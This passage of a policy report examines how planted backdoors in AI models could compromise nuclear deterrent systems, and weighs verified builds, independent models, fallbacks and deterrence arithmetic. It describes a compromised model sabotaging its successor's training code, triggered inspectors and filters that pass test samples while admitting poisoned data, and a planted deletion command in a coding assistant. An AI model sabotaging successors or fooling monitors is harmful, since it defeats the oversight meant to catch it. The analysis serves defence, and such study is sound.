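A model that helps build its successor is a close counterpart to Thompson's compiler. AI companies already use models to write code and aim to automate more of their research. A compromised model could alter its successor's training code, and the successor could do the same to the next model. Forethought describes such a chain ending in military systems. A capable model could adapt its sabotage to new code, whereas Thompson's rules had to match particular source code. But each change would also give human reviewers a chance to detect the sabotage.

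A model can also pick up traits from another model's output, even when that output seems unrelated to them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Banerjee and Aarne report that it happens only if both models derive from the same base model. An owner that needs artificial crises to train its planner should therefore generate them with ordinary simulation software or with a model from a different base.

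AI inspectors could also carry triggers. Forethought warns that a planted password could hijack the models that monitor other models, and an inspector might read the password in a suspect model's output. An attacker could also corrupt the data used to train a filter, so that the filter misses data poisoned later. Banerjee and Aarne recommend slipping known bad samples into the data to see whether the filters catch them, but a filter with its own trigger could catch every test sample and still let the attacker's data through.

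Wheeler's approach suggests a partial answer. Like his second compiler, an inspector does not have to be free of sabotage, as long as whoever corrupted the suspect model has not also corrupted the inspector. To reduce that risk, the owner can use inspectors from different developers and choose them after the model is finished. This check is weaker than comparing two compilers, because inspectors give opinions instead of files that must match exactly, and models from different developers may have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

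The regress can end only at something people can check for themselves. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler, are trying to reduce the unreadable binary code from which they build an entire operating system. They also used Wheeler's method to check their compiler and got identical results on three systems, though the compilers they used were related. The equivalent for AI would be a small model that people build from data they have checked, with code they wrote themselves. This is plausible for a classifier of radar returns, but nobody has shown how to build a capable general planner that way.

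### Which planters a verified build stops

Suppose an owner does everything described here, with two computing centres, jointly generated random numbers, recorded data and sealed weights.

| Planter | Does the verified build stop them? |
|---|---|
| Someone who swaps the weights file after training | Yes, if the fingerprint check is itself secure |
| A computing centre that departs from the recipe | Yes, if the other centre is honest |
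| Someone who tampers with the random numbers | Yes, if one contributor is honest |
| The maker of a purchased base model | No, unless the owner trains from scratch |
| An insider who writes the training code | Only if reviewers notice |
| Whoever supplies web pages, labels or simulated crises | No, but the records may help to trace them |
| A compromised AI that writes data or code | Only if reviewers or filters notice |

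A verified build stops the planters best placed to hide a backdoor from every detector, because the strongest known constructions require control of the weights or the random numbers. If a planter can only mislabel data, Kaneko's theorem limits what they can hide, provided the rest of the training does not depend on the trigger rule. A verified build can supply much of the evidence that this condition holds.

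Controlling the build and inspecting the model therefore work better together than either does alone. In the earlier illustration, 20 undetectable backdoors among 10,000 models kept residual doubt from falling below about 0.2%. If a verified build stopped 16 of those 20, that minimum would fall to about 0.04%. Insiders might have planted some of the remaining four by hiding an undetectable construction in the training code, which both centres would run as written. An owner with few trusted reviewers should probably assign them to the code first, since it is far shorter than the data and people can read it.

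## How much assurance can the whole weapon system have when the model is in doubt?

After a careful build and every available inspection, an owner will still have some doubt about its model. Reese and colleagues concluded from TrojAI that no single safeguard is sufficient and recommended combining several. One way is to design the rest of the weapon system so that the model's contents matter less. The owner then claims that a trigger in the model, if there is one, could not cause a particular harm. To support that claim, it has to name the harm and show what else would have to go wrong for it to happen.

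### What surrounds the model

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka argues that analysts should examine a model together with its permissions, memory, tools and recovery systems. If a backdoored model can only chat, its trigger can at worst make it write misleading text. If the model can edit files in an isolated workspace, it can destroy that workspace, but the owner can restore it from a copy. If many machines run the model with shared memory and passwords, one trigger could make it destroy data on all of them, including their backups.

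A system can carry a planted instruction even when its model is clean. In July 2025 an attacker slipped a command to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant. Inspecting the model's weights would not have revealed the command. Amazon found that a syntax error kept it from running, so the attacker's mistake protected users, not any limit on what the assistant could do.

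Recovery procedures need the same scrutiny. If the owner reacts to a strange plan by reloading last month's copy of the model, that copy may contain the same backdoor. If the hidden rule is in the system's stored memory, replacing the model won't remove the rule.

### Cut sets

A cut set is a group of conditions that the owner can prevent to make a harm impossible. It is minimal if dropping any one of them would reopen a route to the harm. Matsuoka applies the idea to a hidden rule that destroys data on many machines. For the harm to occur, the rule has to exist, survive until it is needed and receive its trigger. The system also has to have permission to act on something valuable, and recovery has to fail. Preventing any one of these conditions is enough. To keep the trigger from arriving, the owner would have to stop an attacker from broadcasting it and infected machines from passing it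 to one another.

The retaliation planner makes a small example. The harm is that most of the surviving missiles stay unused after the leader orders retaliation. It depends on five conditions:

- B: the planner contains a backdoor.
- T: the trigger reaches the planner.
- S: someone falsifies the missile status reports that the planner reads.
- C: nobody corrects the plan using a separate count of surviving missiles.
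- F: the leader has no other plan that would work in time.

The harm occurs if

((B and T) or S) and C and F.

| Minimal cut set | What the owner has to achieve |
|---|---|
| C | Crews report their missiles over a separate channel, and officers correct any plan that doesn't match |
| F | The leader can order a fixed plan that needs no AI |
| B and S | The model is clean and the status reports are genuine |
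| T and S | No trigger can reach the model and the status reports are genuine |

Even if a perfect certificate for the model prevented B, false status reports could still produce a bad plan and cause the harm. A reliable separate count would prevent the harm whatever the model contained.

No safeguard is perfectly reliable, so the owner also needs probabilities. Suppose the chance of a sabotaged plan is 2%, the separate count fails to correct it 5% of the time, and the fixed plans fail 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, the chance of the harm is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. But an attack that destroyed the main communication lines could defeat both the count and the fixed plans, which would make the true risk much higher.

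Matsuoka warns that a list of permissions is not a real control if the model itself interprets it, so something outside the model has to enforce the limit. His analysis concerns systems that take harmful actions, which an owner can often stop by removing permissions. Removing permissions doesn't help against a blocking trigger, so the example needs the separate count and the fixed plans.

### Ten units and one model

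Many forces already have spare missiles, submarines or aircraft, but these may all depend on the same model. Suppose ten units each need a model to retaliate, each model has a 2% chance of containing a disabling trigger, and the attacker can deliver any trigger that exists.

If all ten units run the same model, either all of them have the trigger or none do, so the chance of total failure is 2%. If they run ten fully independent models, the chance is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷. The average loss is 0.2 units in both cases.

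An owner will usually need more than one working unit. If its threat is credible only with eight of the ten working, three failures would remove that credibility. With independent models, the chance of three or more failures is about 0.09%, which is no longer negligible but is still less than a twentieth of 2%.

The models are also unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose each still has a 2% chance of a trigger, but a tenth of that risk comes from something they all share, such as a dataset.

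| Separate builds | Chance that all fail, if fully independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 0.20% |

The second build brings almost all of the benefit. Further builds cannot reduce the risk below the shared 0.2%, much as undetectable backdoors limit how far residual doubt can be reduced. An owner with three builds should pay to remove what they have in common before paying for a fourth.

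The planter's intentions can also make triggers in different builds less independent than accidental faults would be. A foreign service that wants to disable a whole force has a reason to get into every build, and a contractor it recruits for one may help it get into another.

Units can lose their independence after they enter service if their models exchange messages. Matsuoka works through a hypothetical case with two groups of AI agents. An infected agent passes the hidden rule to an average of 0.75 others within the first group and 0.45 within the second, so the infection would die out in either group alone. But the groups also infect each other, so the infection grows by about 9% each round.

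### Do separately built programs fail together?

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested 27 programs written separately by students at two universities. The programs addressed a simple missile-defence problem, deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 tests before the main trial of a million tests.

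Six versions never failed, and every version was right more than 99% of the time. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

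Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method still criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, against an expected 115. Versions from different companies' agents, or in different programming languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, because it corrected mistakes that only one version made, though not those that two of the three shared. The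 worst single version failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test and also found a partial benefit. They used twelve models to write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures.

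Models that answer questions directly show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Forecasting is closer to a retaliation planner's work than multiple-choice tests. A state that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get three planners that misjudge the same crisis.

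### Would they share a trigger?

All of these studies measured unintended errors. They show that three models may agree on a bad plan, but they don't give the probability that three models share a planted trigger. That probability depends on whether the trigger can reach all three through common data or a common ancestor model.

*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". The teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse any request ending in a particular two-letter string. The students trained on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. In two of the three model families, students learned the backdoor from those 150 examples even without a teacher, and refused 87% to 93% of triggered requests. In the third family, students refused about 10% without the teacher and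 95% with it. An owner that wants independent models therefore has to train them on separate data as well as derive them from separate parent models.

A simple trigger could realistically spread through shared training data. The number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed barely changed with the size of the model, so one batch of planted web pages could reach several builds that look unrelated. A shared base model is also dangerous, even when each buyer retrains it for a different job. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after training on an unrelated task.

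A different base model may not block every hidden influence either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that subliminal learning can occur without a shared base, though more weakly. Earlier experiments had suggested that it needed one. Their student models learned only from lists of numbers produced by teacher models that preferred a certain animal. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students ended up preferring the animal more than any control model did, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in that group. With different architectures, 14% did, and the median rise was 2.5 points. These were small models with harmless preferences, and nobody has shown that a trigger can travel this way. It is still more cautious to avoid training every build on crisis scenarios generated by a single AI.

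An owner cannot establish by testing that two versions of the model fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. If each version fails on one input in a million, independence predicts that both will fail together on one in a trillion. By the rule of three, it would take three trillion tests without a joint failure to support that figure. The evidence for independence has to come from records showing that the versions were built with different data, base models, staff and equipment.

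### Fallbacks and people

A fallback without AI is more likely to be independent, because it is not trained on anyone's data. It could be fixed plans that staff prepare in peacetime, or simple rule-based software that people can read. Suppose 60 missiles survive an attack and the fixed plans can use 40 of them. The owner could then certify that no trigger in the planner can reduce retaliation below 40 missiles, provided the officers switch to the fixed plans when they should.

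That proviso is the weak point, because a crash is obvious but a sabotaged planner may produce a plausible plan that uses only 15 missiles. The fallback can help here too, if officers treat any plan that uses fewer missiles than the fixed one as a reason to switch. The fallback also needs its own communications and regular practice, or it may not work when needed.

Requiring human authorisation protects less well against a misleading plan than against unauthorised action. The Federation of American Scientists warns in its memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* that automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a machine, can turn a decision-maker into an observer. It recommends testing operators in realistic conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Two officers who read the same screen are also a poor check on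 each other, so at least one needs information that didn't pass through the model.

Adding safeguards can make a system less secure. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding guards at nuclear sites may have this effect. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments show the need for careful planning but do not rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. Adding a second model requires the same care, because it brings another supplier and another group of people with access. The owner should add one only where it removes a dependence on the first.

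### Why each veto is also a weakness

Redundancy can serve either half of the always/never requirement at the other's expense. Suppose a check on launch orders makes two kinds of error. It approves 1% of unauthorised orders and blocks 1% of valid ones. The owner can combine three such checks in different ways. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Unauthorised order gets through | Valid order fails |
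|---|---|---|
| One check | 1% | 1% |
| Three checks, all must approve | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Three checks, any one can approve | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Three checks, two must approve | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If all three checks must approve a retaliatory launch, any one of them can block it, so an attacker needs a trigger in only one. If the checks are AI models that each have an independent 2% chance of containing a blocking trigger, the chance that at least one contains it is 5.9%, almost three times the risk with a single model. Requiring two approvals out of three makes both wrongful launches and blocked retaliation less likely than with a single model, but only to the extent that the models fail independently. A trigger in all three would defeat the vote, and so would an accidental error that two of them make at the same time.

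The owner also has to decide what happens when the checks disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This works for a railway because a stopped train is usually safe, but a retaliatory force has no comparably safe response. One trigger can disarm the state if disagreement stops the force, or help to start a war if disagreement lets it proceed. It is better to hand the decision to people with separate information and a fixed plan, but this works only if they have time to use both.

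Vetoes should therefore go where they mainly prevent unauthorised action, such as the locks on the weapons. They should be simple devices without AI. Spare routes should go where a blocking trigger would do the most damage, such as planning and communications. Every spare route should still pass through the locks.

### What an owner could certify

The strength of a system-level certificate depends on the model's job. The Federation of American Scientists notes that using AI to model how warheads age carries less operational risk than using it for early warning or decision support. In the table below, a "strong" claim rests on safeguards that work whatever the model contains. A "moderate" claim also needs people or separate equipment to perform as they did in exercises. A "weak" claim depends on the models being free of planted triggers or independent, which the owner cannot establish directly.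 The ratings are judgements about general designs, and a badly built system would rate lower.

| System | Claim against unauthorised action | Claim against a blocking or misleading trigger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory tool that summarises reports | Strong: its output cannot reach a weapon | Moderate: staff can work from the original reports | A complete map of where the output goes, and exercises in which the tool is missing or wrong |
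| Sensor classifier | Strong, if it cannot start a launch by itself | Moderate: other kinds of sensor with rule-based software can reveal a missed attack or contradict a false one | Records showing that the sensors, data and software are separate, and trials with planted backdoors |
| Planning model | Strong: officers and coded locks control the weapons | Moderate for the minimum retaliation that fixed plans can deliver, weak for anything beyond it | Inspection of the locks, and timed exercises in which the planner gives bad plans without warning |
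| Autonomous retaliatory force | Weak once the leader has switched it on, because the models themselves decide when to act | Weak: if one model fails, only other models can take over | Records of separate builds and trials with planted backdoors, which describe the checks but cannot rule out a shared trigger |

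## How should a state weigh doubts about its own deterrent?

A state that has inspected its model and built safeguards around it must still decide how much doubt to accept. The answer depends on what a trigger would do. A deterrent can still work if there is a fair chance that a trigger would make retaliation fail, because a rival doesn't have to be certain of retaliation to fear it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a trigger that would launch an attack nobody ordered.

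### How likely does retaliation have to be?

Suppose a rival would gain G from attacking and would lose C if the owner retaliated. If R is the probability of retaliation, the threat deters the rival when

R × C > G.

If C is 100 times G, any R above 1% is enough. Suppose both sides think retaliation is 90% likely if the owner's model is clean, and both see a 5% chance of a trigger that would block it. R falls from 90% to 85.5%, which is still far above 1%. This assumes that the rival knows no more than the owner, which would be false if the rival had planted the trigger.

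The British defence minister Denis Healey's similar rule for the Cold War was that a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Soviet Union, but reassuring the allies took 95%. Santoro and Glosserman (2016), in *Healey is Wrong*, object that deterrence is now the harder task. They argue that Russia, China and North Korea will take military risks close to home, where they think they have more at stake than the United States and can make it back down. In the formula, that means a larger G and a smaller R. If the loss from retaliation would be only 1.25 times the gain, R has to exceed 80%, and a 5% doubt makes the attack worthwhile by lowering R from 82% to 78%. States that rely on conventional weapons for deterrence are more likely to have such a thin margin.

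The formula also ignores the rival's fear of being attacked first. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, compared what a Soviet leader could expect from striking and from waiting. Waiting might lead to peace or to being struck. His "critical risk" is the probability of being struck at which the two choices look equally good.

Let peace be worth 0 to the rival, the gain from an attack 1, and suffering a nuclear strike −100, whether it comes first or in retaliation. Striking is worth 1 − 100R. Waiting is worth −100q, where q is the rival's estimate of the chance that the owner will strike first. Striking looks better when q is greater than R − 0.01. If R is 85.5%, the rival would strike only if it put the chance of being attacked above 84.5%. If R is only 5%, the simple condition still holds, but the rival would strike as soon as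 it put that chance above 4%, and an ambiguous radar warning might be enough to raise its estimate that far.

A few points of doubt therefore matter little to a deterrent with a wide margin, but an owner shouldn't let R fall towards the minimum. Ellsberg also wanted a wide margin because estimates of a rival's thinking may be wrong or go out of date, and because leaders sometimes act on impulse. He described his framework as, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions". The formulas here are illustrations in the same spirit.

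An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues, by contrast, that even a slight loss of confidence that nuclear weapons are always available for authorised launch could be destabilising, although general uncertainty about the nuclear balance might also make a first strike less tempting. The arithmetic suggests that a rival's temptation to strike first is the smaller worry. A state that distrusts its own deterrent may do more damage by building extra weapons or planning to launch them earlier.

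### Why unauthorised action needs a stricter standard

A blocking trigger does harm only if an attack comes anyway or if doubt about the deterrent is large enough to encourage one, whereas an unauthorised-action trigger can start the war. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an unordered strike that kills ten million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives. That probability is a million times the limit that the Walske criteria set for the accidental detonation of a warhead in normal conditions. A trigger that makes the model report a false attack should be held to the same strict standard as an unauthorised-action trigger.

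In the earlier illustration of detectors, residual doubt could not fall below about 0.2%, however many detectors the model passed. If the backdoor would block retaliation, that doubt lowers R from 90% to 89.8%, and the owner can reasonably stop inspecting. If the backdoor would launch missiles, 0.2% is far too much, and more inspection won't reduce it. The two halves of the always/never requirement therefore need different kinds of certificate. An owner with a wide margin can accept a few percent of doubt about the model for "always", but the evidence for "never" has to come from locks and procedures that work whatever the model contains.

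American warhead designers have long worked to a similar ranking. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, list the Pentagon's requirements for a warhead in order of priority, with nuclear safety first and operational reliability fourth. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that the modernisation of US nuclear command should put more emphasis on control and avoiding accidents.

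But an owner can't just maximise safety and accept whatever reliability is left. Feaver and Geers note in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that many measures meant to secure one endanger the other. For example, a testing moratorium kept the designers of the W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, from making it inherently safe if its explosive went off by accident, so they added a mechanical safety device. The device later corroded. According to Miller and colleagues, it failed to finish arming in a large number of the warheads that inspectors sampled, so a large fraction of the force would have been duds, and the number was growing with age. A lock designed to contain a suspect AI could also make the deterrent less reliable.

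### What does a doubt of 2% mean?

A 2% doubt about a shared model means the owner sees a 2% chance that every copy has the trigger and a 98% chance that none does. This is different from a failure rate, such as 2% of warheads being duds.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) also treats confidence as a degree of belief, and compares it to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, listeners can put 95% confidence in the next one. The owner of a deterrent AI has no such track record, because nobody has a list of past deterrent models showing which were sabotaged.

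Confidence in a conclusion also falls as the argument for it gets longer. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a case that an AI system would not help cyberattackers. The argument had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). By the same arithmetic, 99.9% confidence in the conclusion would require about 99.986% in each, and it is hard to imagine anyone justifying that figure for a claim like "no foreign service recruited our data contractor". Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might support it better than one long chain.

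A state's doubt about its deterrent can also change even if the model doesn't. If counterintelligence officers discover that a rival has recruited someone at the company that labelled the training data, the state might reasonably raise its doubt from 1% to 10% immediately.

Such numbers can still help. Hellman, writing about estimating the risk of nuclear war, thinks an estimate accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude can be useful, though he concedes that the methods engineers use for power stations fit deterrence badly. A cooling pump either works or doesn't, while crises vary in severity and depend heavily on people.

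For a blocking trigger, a rough estimate is often all an owner needs. If the doubt is between 0.5% and 5%, R is between 85.5% and 89.6% in the earlier example, and the rival is deterred either way. A rough estimate is much less helpful for unauthorised action, because if an estimate of one in a million might be a thousand times too low, the true probability could be one in a thousand.

### Expected value, worst cases and ambiguity

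Suppose an AI planner delivers effective retaliation 95% of the time if it has no planted trigger, and never if it has one. Human staff working without AI are slower and succeed 80% of the time. The state's best guess is that there is a 2% chance of a trigger, but its experts could defend any estimate from 0.1% to 20%. Should the state use the AI planner?

Standard expected-value reasoning uses only the best guess of a probability, not the range around it. In 1961, the year after his paper on deterrence, Ellsberg described a choice that shows why many people resist this. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Offered the same prize for drawing either red or black, many people bet on red, as if they thought black less likely than red. When the options are "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow", as if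 they thought black more likely than red. No single probability for black fits both choices. People seem to prefer odds they know, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

Defenders of expected value see an error in this pattern. Others have built decision rules around it. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a decision-maker who can't settle on one probability should keep a set of them and judge each option by its worst expected result within that set. Ellsberg himself had suggested a compromise that gives some weight to the best guess and some to the worst result. Here is how the rules treat the planner:

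| Rule | Retaliation with the AI planner | Retaliation without AI | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the best guess (2%) | 93% | 80% | Use the planner |
| Half weight on the best guess, half on the top of the range | 85% | 80% | Use the planner |
| Top of the range only (20%) | 76% | 80% | Do without |
| Worst-case planning: assume there is a trigger | 0% | 80% | Do without |

An owner who decides by expected value has to count what it gives up by refusing a useful tool, which in this case is 13 points of reliability. The weakness of this method is that it gives a 2% estimate from sixty careful trials the same weight as an unsupported guess of 2%.

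Worst-case planning makes sense for preventing unauthorised action, where the harm is enormous and a simple lock costs little. It doesn't work as a general rule because every option has a terrible worst case. For example, the staff planners might be dead or cut off from the missiles, in which case both columns would be 0%.

Judging by the top of the range is easier to justify when the risk comes from a planter than when it comes from the weather, because a planter looks for whatever the checks miss. But the result depends on where the range stops. The planner still wins with 80.8% if the top is 15%, but loses with 79.8% if the top is 16%. An official could get a preferred answer by adjusting the range, so the owner should set it before anyone compares the options.

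### What each option costs

The owner has more than two choices. In this table, the AI-free force works in 80% of the cases where the planner fails, assuming the failures are independent and officers notice them in time.

| Option | Retaliation if the doubt is 2% | Retaliation if the doubt is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the doubt | 93% | 76% |
| Pay for checks that halve the doubt | 94% | 86% |
| Use no AI | 80% | 80% |
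| Keep an AI-free force alongside the planner | 99% | 95% |

The AI-free force does best in both columns and makes the argument over the true level of doubt much less important. However, it requires a second set of weapons, crews and communications, and it can backfire if the owner chooses the wrong weapons. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put fixed, unprotected missiles in Europe. They would hardly have improved retaliation, because a surprise attack could destroy them, but they would have made an American first strike more effective and so given Soviet leaders more reason to strike early. An owner that keeps its oldest silo missiles as the AI-free reserve could create a similar problem, so submarines with fixed plans would be safer.

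A much cheaper backup is to let commanders retaliate on their own authority if they lose contact with the leadership. Feaver and Geers, who describe this option as essentially free, report that up to seven senior US commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. But a commander who can act alone can also make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below. A state that adopted this backup to guard against a blocking trigger would therefore raise its risk of an unauthorised launch, which is the risk it can least tolerate.

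Limiting the AI's role reduces performance but requires no extra spending. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists conditions that make a use less risky: low stakes, similar commercial uses, time for people to review the output, a clear right answer, the ability to carry on without the AI, and a way to limit the damage if it fails. An AI that writes plans during an attack meets few of these conditions. The same model could instead draft plans in peacetime, when staff would have months to check them before locking them in. The state would keep some of the benefit, but the plans could not adapt to whichever missiles had survived.

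More checks are worth funding while they cost little and still find problems. For scale, HSToday reported that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) asked for $48.9 million in fiscal year 2023 for a new programme against subversion of the stockpile and its supporting facilities. The table probably overstates the benefit of this option, though. If the doubt is as high as 20% because people planting triggers know how to evade the checks, more checks of the same kind won't halve it.

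Accepting the doubt costs nothing at first and is reasonable for a blocking trigger if the margin is wide. The political leadership should make that choice after seeing the full range of estimates, because a contractor or programme office has an interest in reporting only the best guess.

### Certifying warheads that nobody can test

The United States already relies on expert judgement for nuclear weapons it can't fully test. It last exploded a nuclear device in 1992. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* requires the responsible officials to assess every type of warhead each year. According to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025), at least one weapon of each type goes to a plant in Texas for inspection and non-nuclear tests, three independent teams make their own assessments, and Sandia's director signs a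 letter that reaches the president. The directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command also send letters.

Miller, a former director of Livermore, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that assessments of the US nuclear stockpile "are not a proof" and never were, even when the United States was testing, because there were too few explosions to give meaningful statistics. Experts combined the few results with calculations, component tests and generous design margins. Miller was answering Mark Schneider, who wants to resume testing and calls certification a "quasi-political exercise" shaped by the laboratories' vested interests. The government hasn't fully settled whether to resume testing. *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (Navy Times, 2026) reports that in March the nominee backed the latest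 certification, while a State Department official would not rule out full-scale tests.

Miller was much less confident in judgement in 1987. His report with Brown and Alonso found that a third of the designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that experts had considered every one of them reliable. Seven designs shared an unexpected sensitivity to radioactive ageing. The W80 cruise-missile warhead had passed non-nuclear tests in the cold but gave a small fraction of its expected yield when designers exploded one at low temperature, so cold was in effect an unplanted trigger. Miller now thinks that better experiments and computers ten million times more powerful make up for the lack of nuclear tests. He may well be right, but experts' mistakes are harder to catch without those tests.

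The owner of a deterrent AI would be in a weaker position than these experts in two ways. First, the owner may face deliberate deception, which experts inspecting plutonium do not. The United States handles deliberate sabotage of warheads through a separate programme, Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, and NNSA (2026) has added a ten-year cyber strategy to strengthen it. Second, warhead designs last for decades, and Miller says judgement remains sound only while changes stay close to tested designs. An owner that replaces its model every year or two has far less relevant experience to draw on.

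The owner could still copy much of the procedure. Several laboratories could assess the same model from the same data, while another team plants backdoors in copies to test whether they find them. Each director would sign a separate letter to the leader that states the doubt about blocking triggers as a range and describes the safeguards against unauthorised action. Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories today, and warns that a few demonstration tests could make it worse because they would probably succeed. A long run of flawless exercises could likewise create overconfidence in an AI planner.

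The letters are useful only if a director can refuse to sign. Miller and colleagues feared in 1987 that if responsible engineers would not certify a rebuilt weapon, pressure might produce others who would, and they compared this to the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A government that has spent years and billions on an AI planner would face the same temptation, so the law should require any refusal, and the reasons for it, to go directly to the president and Congress.

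## How do doubts about the deterrent change a rival's calculation?

In calculating deterrence, we have so far assumed that a rival knows no more about the owner's AI than the owner does. A rival that planted a trigger knows much more and can choose when to set it off.

### One doubt and three rivals

In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a blocking trigger in the owner's retaliation planner lowered the average chance of retaliation from 90% to 85.5%, but few rivals would arrive at that figure themselves.

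| Rival | Chance of retaliation it expects |
|---|---|
| Planted a trigger and is sure it works | 0% |
| Planted nothing and suspects nobody else | 90% |
| Planted nothing but sees a 5% chance that a third state did | 85.5% to 90% |

The last rival cannot send the trigger itself, so it benefits only if the third state does so at the right moment or shares the secret, or if the trigger condition arises by chance. The figure is 85.5% if the rival is certain that one of these will happen and 90% if it is certain that none will.

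Rivals that planted nothing are therefore deterred almost as before. The 5% is mainly the chance that one rival has planted a trigger and expects no retaliation at all, and a wide margin on average does not protect the owner from that rival. Even that rival would attack only if it trusted its trigger and wanted something that only an attack could bring.

An owner should divide its doubt among the suspects. If four of its five percentage points of doubt concern a distant state with no reason to attack and one concerns a hostile neighbour, the owner is much safer than if the shares were reversed.

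A rival might also suspect that a third state planted a trigger for false warning or unauthorised action to start a war between the rival and the deterrent's owner. The rival would then fear an attack that the owner's leaders never intended, and threats from those leaders would not reduce that fear.

### Why a planter has to keep its advantage secret

A state can parade its nuclear missiles because an enemy that knows about them still can't stop them all. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, contrast this with cyberattacks, which usually stop working once the target learns enough to block them. They call this the cyber commitment problem. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

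To make the deterrent's owner back down in a dispute, a state that has planted a trigger would have to show that it exists, and the owner could then switch to another model or to fixed plans. If the planter keeps the trigger secret, the two sides enter the crisis with different beliefs about who would win a war. The planter sees no need to yield, and the owner raises the stakes further than it otherwise would because it doesn't know that its deterrent has failed. The owner's allies may also take risks because they count on its protection.

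An East German intelligence officer obtained documents describing a Cold War version of this idea, a secret US programme called CANOPY WING. The documents include a plan to use computer-simulated voices to send false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that the United States could have used such methods only once, as part of a massive attack, because the Soviet Union would have rebuilt its systems afterwards.

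An undetected compromise may be the most dangerous case. Complicated systems offer some protection because they give intruders more chances to make a mistake and leave clues. A computationally undetectable backdoor would leave no detectable clues in the model itself, though investigators might still find the person who planted it.

A planter could reveal its trigger if the owner had no time to respond. If the owner needed two days to switch to fixed plans, the planter could demonstrate the trigger and demand concessions within that time. But the owner could break the deal once it had restored its deterrent. A state that has planted nothing could also claim that it has, and an owner that believes the claim might withdraw a sound model. If the owner finds a real trigger that it can't remove quickly, either side may feel pressure to strike before it loses its chance.

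### How sure does the planter have to be?

Let w be the planter's confidence that its trigger will block retaliation. As before, an attack gains G and retaliation costs C. If retaliation is certain whenever the trigger fails, the planter's expected loss is (1 − w) × C, so attacking pays only if

w > 1 − G/C.

| Cost of retaliation, compared with the gain | Confidence the planter needs |
|---|---|
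| 1.25 times | 20% |
| 4 times | 75% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 100 times | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |

The planter's doubt therefore protects an owner whose retaliation would be devastating much better than one that relies on a modest conventional threat.
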